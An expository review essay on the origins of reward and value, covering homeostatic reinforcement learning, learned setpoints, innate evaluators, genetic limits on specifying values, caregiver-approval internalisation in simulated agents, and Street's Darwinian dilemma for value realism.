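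The bonus reproduces overeating, but it is unrelated to need, so adding it means accepting part of the objection. Juechems and Summerfield do this more openly, acknowledging that pleasure alone drives some behaviour, such as sneaking an extra bite of dessert when full.

Exploration by a well-fed animal is harder to explain, because no known bodily level is too low. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and call novelty and social rewards a key challenge. One could add a need for new experiences that builds up again over time, as Metoyer did for his artificial agents. But in an animal, such a need explains little unless researchers can measure it separately from exploration, as they can measure blood sugar separately from eating.

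### Setpoints for money and status

Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to needs that people learn. They propose that people form setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and try to keep these in balance along with hunger and thirst. A school student choosing a career can then adopt the goal of becoming a lawyer without comparing the rewards of every possible future, and value studying because it brings her closer to law school.

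Some human behaviour seems to aim for a setpoint. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to stop work once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. Drivers who wanted as much money as possible for their time would work longer on good days. But Juechems and Summerfield recognise that getting richer does not always reduce the desire for more money, which is hard to explain with a wealth setpoint.

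They also cite birds that take more risks when foraging at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. This supports the idea of a target but not the cautious curve described earlier. If a bird needs five units of energy to live until morning, a guaranteed three units won't keep it alive, so an even chance of six or none is the better choice. A smooth drive would need a threshold to explain this choice.

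Juechems and colleagues tested the idea of balance more directly by asking people to manage a virtual zoo while a scanner recorded their brain activity. On each turn, participants chose between an offer of lions and an offer of elephants. Their earnings equaled the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. One more lion would raise this to three, while three more elephants would add nothing.

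Participants gave roughly equal weight to the size of the offers and the existing imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Activity in part of the nearby anterior cingulate cortex tracked the imbalance itself.

These results suggest that the brain can compute progress towards a balance, not just the amount gained. They are weaker evidence for learned setpoints. The payment rule made balancing the sensible strategy, so participants did not need to want equal numbers for their own sake. The zoo also had no target size, since more pairs of animals always meant more money. Juechems and Summerfield note that both animals were worth money, which limits what the experiment can show about separate needs.

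A learned setpoint also needs an origin. Evolution presumably supplied the setpoints for food and water, but it did not supply one for becoming a lawyer. A student cannot have chosen this goal for its reward if the reward consists of getting closer to the goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals that serve them, and that people adopt goals from friends and advertising. The first suggestion avoids this circularity, because a career can get its value from the food and shelter it provides, but it does not easily explain why someone would go hungry to climb a mountain. They admit that they do not know how people set their goals, and think the process is partly arbitrary.

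### Choosing without a common scale

Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines every need into one number. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally puts different goods on a common scale. They accept that it may be able to, but argue that many choices don't require it. For example, someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if desperately thirsty and the car if they need to travel. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents first and consider the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar.

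An agent can also learn what to do without recording what each action is worth. In one of Hayden and Niv's examples, four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that strengthens any action whose result is better than expected could end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses one of the best actions, but its action strengths do not show that the second action is better than the first.

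People sometimes behave as if they learn this way. In a 2015 experiment, participants learned about one pair of options that sometimes won and another pair that sometimes lost. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair. It had a lower value, but they had learned to prefer it to the option it was originally paired with.

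This is good evidence against a stored value for every option, but weaker evidence against homeostatic reward. The agent with the juice still has to register whether each result was better than expected. If it must learn about both food and water, it needs some way of comparing the two. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning models assume a common scale in this limited sense.

The homeostatic formula can also produce behavior much like that of the thirsty person choosing the orange. If n and m are both 10, an animal short of six units of food and one of water has a drive of almost 6, and a drink is worth practically nothing to it. The animal acts on its greater need and ignores the other until the two are nearly equal.

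Hayden and Niv suggest a test of whether neurons use a common scale. If they do, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this with new combinations of offers.

### Attending to the most urgent need

The formulas so far assume that an animal knows its internal state exactly. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had only unreliable readings of its body and could not attend closely to all of them at once.

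The agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with two squares of food and two of water. Its food and water levels fell by one unit per step, and it died if either reached zero. Its air level fell while it stood on water, but running out of air could not kill it. A fourth signal never changed and served as a control. The agent used an approach called active inference, choosing plans that it expected to produce readings close to "full" rather than collecting reward.

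The probabilities that each of the four readings showed the true level could add up to at most 2.6. One agent divided its attention equally, so every reading was correct 65% of the time. Another focused on whichever need it believed was most urgent, so that reading was correct 90% of the time and the others about 57%.

Over 11 layouts of the grid, with 32 runs of 100 trials in each, the agent that followed its needs survived 41.4% of trials, compared with 19.9% for the agent with equal attention. An agent that attended to its least urgent need did significantly worse than the one with equal attention, so unequal attention alone did not help. Even an agent that knew exactly how its world worked survived only about 66% of trials. No agent survived in the layouts with the most distant supplies.

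In easy layouts, where hunger was the main danger, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that could shift its attention between needs. When the more urgent need alternated between food and water, the flexible agent's survival rate was 23.5 percentage points higher.

More accurate readings could help the agent recognise what it needs, but they also affect how it plans. There were six possible levels, and a wrong reading was equally likely to show any of the other five. If a reading is correct with probability p, the benefit the agent expects to see from filling an empty need is proportional to p − (1 − p)/5. This is 0.88 for the urgent need, which the agent attends to, and 0.48 for the others, so filling the urgent need counts about 1.8 times as much in its plans as filling another.

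This second effect seems to matter more. When Grimbly and colleagues stopped the planner from using the differences in accuracy, the agent lost about half of its advantage. When only the planner used them, the agent did at least as well as the full version in five easy layouts. The agent may therefore survive mainly because its urgent need carries more weight, much as a large shortage does in the homeostatic formula. As the next experiment, Grimbly and colleagues propose a comparison with an agent that senses all its needs equally well but gives extra weight to the most urgent one.

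## Evolution, genes and upbringing as sources of value

People may learn some of their setpoints from others, but an animal cannot learn all its standards of good and bad, because it needs at least one to start learning.

### The regress argument

Batali and Grundy, who simulated creatures with inherited evaluators, give this argument in a simple form. When an animal learns, an evaluator has to judge whether each change in its behaviour is an improvement. If the animal learned that evaluator, another one must have guided the learning. At least one evaluator must therefore be unlearned, or the regress would be infinite. A child might tidy her room to earn a gold star, want the star because it brings praise, and want praise because it has often come with a hug, but the chain has to end in something she liked without learning to.

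Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. A random change in behaviour is very unlikely to help an animal, yet the changes that learning produces usually do. He argued that evolution must have equipped animals to pick out the behaviour worth strengthening. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, reports that Lorenz jokingly called this built-in teacher the "innate schoolmarm".

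Dawkins, in *Sustainability Doesn’t Come Naturally*, illustrates the idea with the American song sparrow. A young sparrow raised alone babbles at random and repeats the fragments that sound right, until it sings the song of its species. On his account, the bird inherits a template of how the song should sound, but not the movements that produce it.

The argument does not show how much is innate, or how specific it is. It requires only one unlearned evaluator, which could be far more general than the sparrow's template. Lorenz considered a general one for rats. Curt Richter had offered rats the separate components of their diet, including individual amino acids, and they ate the right proportion of each. They were probably the first rats to put together protein in this way, so evolution could hardly have given them a detector for every ingredient. Lorenz suggested, as an untested hypothesis,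 that a rat eats a little of each food and remembers how it felt afterwards. A single sense of feeling well or ill could then teach it many preferences.

He thought the appetite for salt might work similarly. But Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever even though they had never tasted salt while seriously short of sodium, so a memory of feeling better afterwards does not easily explain their behavior.

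The argument also applies only to learning what to do or want. An animal can learn that a creak comes before a rustle without judging whether either is good.

Senchuk doubts that the line between innate and learned behaviour stays clear even when an innate mechanism, or "schoolmarm", does the teaching. He imagines chicks that learn to peck at red seeds by first pecking at red spots inside their eggshells. The spots appear only if the outside temperature is within certain limits, so the innate mechanism depends on the weather. The example is far-fetched, and it mainly makes the pecking hard to classify. It does not undermine the regress argument, because something in the chick must still make pecking at red spots worth repeating.

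### Stand-ins for fitness

The unlearned evaluator could reward fitness itself only in principle, because an animal has no sense organ for the number of its descendants and the result comes far too late to learn from. A human birth comes about nine months after conception. If γ, the discount on later rewards, were 0.99 per day, then at conception the birth would count for only about 7% of its full value, and the learner could credit it to any of thousands of events in between. Grandchildren arrive decades later. In contrast, the brain senses sweetness almost immediately.

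Selection also cannot use what individuals work out for themselves. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that what a generation of animals learns is lost when it dies. Someone who understood that sugar provides energy could tell her children, but could not pass that understanding on through her genes. A mutation that made sugar taste better could spread without anyone knowing why it helped.

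A stand-in for fitness works only while it remains correlated with fitness. Lorenz describes birds that eat any white, hard, crumbly substance when they lack calcium. This rule usually works, but he had known birds to poison themselves with carbide. The human liking for sugar fails in a similar but less dangerous way when people consume calorie-free sweeteners.

Contraception similarly separates sexual pleasure from reproduction. If people had inherited a desire for as many descendants as possible, we would expect them to avoid contraception and compete to donate sperm and eggs. Many people want children, but they usually want to raise a few rather than have as many as possible. Selection might eventually strengthen the desire for children, now that sexual desire leads to them less reliably, but modern contraception has existed for only a few generations.

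### What genes can and cannot detect

Sweetness is a convenient stand-in for calories because genes can specify a taste receptor and roughly where its signals go. But friends have no particular taste, sound or shape. Each person has to learn the concept of a friend, and it is not represented by a fixed set of neurons that genes could connect to a reward.

Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. He accepts that they could specify one that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable routes. He compares the problem to building an AI that values trees. Before training, nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form, so nobody can attach a value to it.

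One objection is that concepts might form in similar places in most people's brains. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind divide up their functions very differently. A circuit that detected the concept of a person only in its usual place would miss it in these people. If that circuit made people care about others, people born blind would lack some of this concern.

This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on location, but genes might help the brain find a concept in some other way. Turner put the chance of a circuit that detects thoughts about other people below 4%. He later gave an 8% chance that genes can access several interesting mental events, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. Lehrman's argument gives little reason for that change, because it shows that chicks' pecking begins to develop inside the egg, but not how precisely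 genes can influence what a developed brain responds to.

Steven Byrnes proposes an indirect way for genes to attach value to learned concepts. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds concepts from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is largely innate and contains crude detectors linked to reactions such as fear.

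Suppose an innate detector responds to small, dark, scuttling things. Each time it triggers fear, the learning subsystem adjusts its concepts to predict that reaction. With a step size of 0.1, the concept of a spider would predict 65% of the full reaction after ten spiders. The word "spider" activates the same concept, so it can now cause some fear even when the detector has nothing to respond to. Learning connected the concept to the detector's signal, so the genes did not need to specify where the concept would form. Byrnes also suggests that the steering subsystem can leave a prediction uncorrected when it has no information of its own, so the fear need not fade each time someone mentions a spider that isn't there.

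Turner and Byrnes both think that genes build fairly simple detectors and that much of the rest is learned, so they disagree less than it first appears. Turner emphasises what genes cannot specify directly, while Byrnes explains how a learned concept can reliably gain value anyway. One reply to Turner's post calls a similar process "proxy matching" and gives imprinting as an example. A rough innate preference only has to pick out the right object at the right stage of development. That object is usually the mother bird, though the preference can also pick out something else, such as Lorenz's boots.

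Another reply points out that animals regulated their bodies long before they had complex brains. Evolution could therefore have connected learning to existing signals, such as those for hunger. Turner thought this sounded right but did not see how it made love for one's family easier to explain.

An unlearned reward can also appear long after birth. A comment on *The heritability of human values* gives the example of the sex drive, which rises at puberty because the body develops. The essay itself uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour, to criticise Turner and Pope's theory of human values. But a value can be heritable without genes specifying what is valued. Genes that help people learn quickly could make skill at arithmetic heritable, although there is no gene for detecting numbers.

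The inborn detectors found in animals mostly fit the view Turner and Byrnes share. Newly hatched chicks approach almost anything with a head and neck, then learn what their own companion looks like. The sparrow's template responds to sound, and the rat's innate rule about salt depends on taste and the state of its body. None of these responds to anything as abstract as friendship. However, researchers usually test animals with sights, sounds and tastes, so they would probably miss a more abstract detector. Inborn detectors can also be quite sophisticated. A chick can recognise a walking hen from points of light, which requires combining the movements of many points over time.

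Snake fear is a harder case. One reply to Turner suggests that the senses are biased towards snake-like shapes, and that the extra attention makes a learned fear of them more likely. But in Cook and Mineka's work, monkeys learned about snakes and flowers at fairly similar rates when either signalled food, so extra attention to snakes does not easily explain the fear.

People born blind are also a useful test of Byrnes's proposal. They cannot use an innate visual detector for faces, so if crude detectors teach people to care about others, theirs must respond to voices, touch or smell. This is plausible, but it shows how easily the proposal can fit a new case by adding a detector. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose inferring the brain's reward functions by combining neural-network models, inverse reinforcement learning and comparisons between species.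 Such independent evidence could limit which detectors a theory can assume.

### Learning values from a caregiver

Lorenz recognised two sources for the information that fits an animal's behaviour to its environment, namely its genes and its own experience. Cofnas (2017), in *Innateness as genetic adaptation*, adds culture as a third source, which builds up over generations as genetic information does but is not stored in genes. Culture could explain why people in some places find food bland without spices that cause pain to people elsewhere.

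Children often learn cultural values through approval, but parents are not always there to give it. The temporal-difference equation implies that a child who shares her toys only for praise should gradually stop once nobody praises her. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and use the prediction as a reward when they are alone.

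They tested this with a simulated agent in a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. The agent received a reward of −0.045 for each step forward, and a caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching the square. A four-step trip therefore gave a total reward of 0.22. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the total for the same trip fell to −0.18. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon stopped going to the square.

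Another agent had an additional neural network, which learned from the caregiver's rewards to predict how much approval each action would bring. Its total reward was:

reward = environmental reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted approval

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. With this reward, the agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

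The predicted approval also helped the agent learn in unfamiliar surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and gave the agents another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles. Agents that learned from predicted approval did significantly better than those that stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though ten runs per version may be too few to detect a small difference.

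In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second character reached the square. The agent had to move a boulder out of this character's path. After the caregiver left, the agent kept helping only if it could predict approval.

Internalisation failed when the prediction network received only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's predicted approval kept rising, but it reached the square less often. In one example it moved in loops that its inaccurate network rated highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that an agent praised for moving the boulder, rather than for the other character's success, might conclude that moving boulders was the goal.

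The experiment shows that learned approval can sustain behaviour, but the design makes this easier than it would be for a child. The prediction network learned only while the caregiver was present. If it had kept learning from the lack of approval after the caregiver left, its predictions would have fallen towards zero and the behaviour should have faded. The agent's designers supplied P to mark whether the caregiver was present, but a child would need some way to tell whether praise has stopped because nobody is there to give it or because nobody approves of the behaviour any more.

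The agent's designers built it to find its caregiver's approval rewarding. Upbringing can therefore explain which actions a child comes to value, but the child still needs an unlearned evaluator.

### From evolution to thermodynamics

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) look for the final explanation of reward in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Reinforcement learning takes reward as given, while homeostatic theories derive it from setpoints, which they attribute to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon look beyond evolution because natural selection requires things that already maintain and copy themselves.

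Living things use energy to stay ordered. A candle flame also uses energy to keep its shape, but it burns up the wax it depends on. Hamidi and Deacon describe a hypothetical structure, called an autogen, that does more to preserve itself. It combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process would run down by itself, but if the first supplies material for the container, the container can keep the reacting molecules together. If the container breaks, the reactions can rebuild it. An autogen's own activity can succeed or fail at keeping it in existence, which Hamidi and Deacon regard as a minimal form of agency.

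They acknowledge that this falls well short of explaining human agency, and that they have not shown how such a process could lead to evolution-like selection in a brain. Thermodynamics might help explain how anything came to have needs, but not why a rat short of sodium wants salt or why a chick approaches a head and neck.

Hamidi and Deacon's regress also differs from Batali and Grundy's. An explanation of one animal's learning can stop at an evaluator that the animal did not have to learn. They ask about the evaluator's history, and a historical explanation can nearly always go back further.

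They also use evolution to question some of reinforcement learning's assumptions. They object to treating learning only as a search for the best behaviour, because evolution keeps whatever is good enough to survive and continually produces new ways of living. They also doubt that maximising a single quantity of reward can represent every goal.

Representing a goal in this way requires preferences to satisfy a condition called independence. If an agent prefers A to B, it should still do so when each is mixed equally with the same third option. Hamidi and Deacon argue that an animal with a limit on risk can violate this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal accepts an average risk of death of no more than 5% a day and has these options:

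| Option | Food per day | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Forage in the open | 10 | 10% |
| Forage near the burrow | 2 | 0% |
| Rest | 0 | 0% |

Foraging in the open every day exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers to stay near the burrow. If it has to rest on half its days, foraging in the open on the other days brings an average of 5 units of food at a 5% risk, while foraging near the burrow brings only 1. The animal now prefers the open. An agent that maximised food minus a fixed penalty for risk would never reverse its preference like this, because resting half the time would halve the score of both options.

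The mathematics is sound, but whether animals follow a strict limit on average risk is an empirical question. A reward that falls steeply as danger rises might produce similar behaviour in most situations. Hamidi and Deacon's other example is less convincing. They argue that evolution's products have no single ranking, since grass is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers, but we can infer little from this about whether one grasshopper can rank its own options.

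### Explaining a value and justifying it

Explaining where a value came from does not settle whether anyone should hold it. Natural selection may explain why sex is pleasurable, but a couple who use contraception are not making a mistake just because the sex they enjoy no longer leads to children.

Realists about value think at least some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to them. Sharon Street challenged this view in her 2006 paper "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value". She argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for example by favouring ancestors who cared for their children. Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

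If natural selection shaped people's values without any relation to independent truths about value, those values would be mostly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who recognised these truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. Parents who felt they should protect their children left more descendants because they protected them, whether or not the feeling matched an independent truth. She concludes that value ultimately depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

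In their main reply, realists accept her explanation of the parents but deny that the match between values and truth must be a coincidence. The philosopher David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is generally good. Selection makes creatures value things that help them survive, so what they value tends to promote something good. Survival therefore connects their attitudes to the truth about value, although neither produces the other.

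Street objects that this argument relies on the kind of belief whose reliability is in question. Realists answer that people cannot check their senses without using their senses either, yet few conclude that they should stop trusting them. Some circularity may be unavoidable, but Enoch's argument would also work for creatures with very different values. Dawkins suggests that breeders could eventually produce animals that enjoy having their skin pierced. If those animals could reason, they might assume that injury is good and conclude that selective breeding had given them reliable values. Enoch's argument can reassure someone who already has good reason to think survival is good, but it would not help that person persuade the animals.
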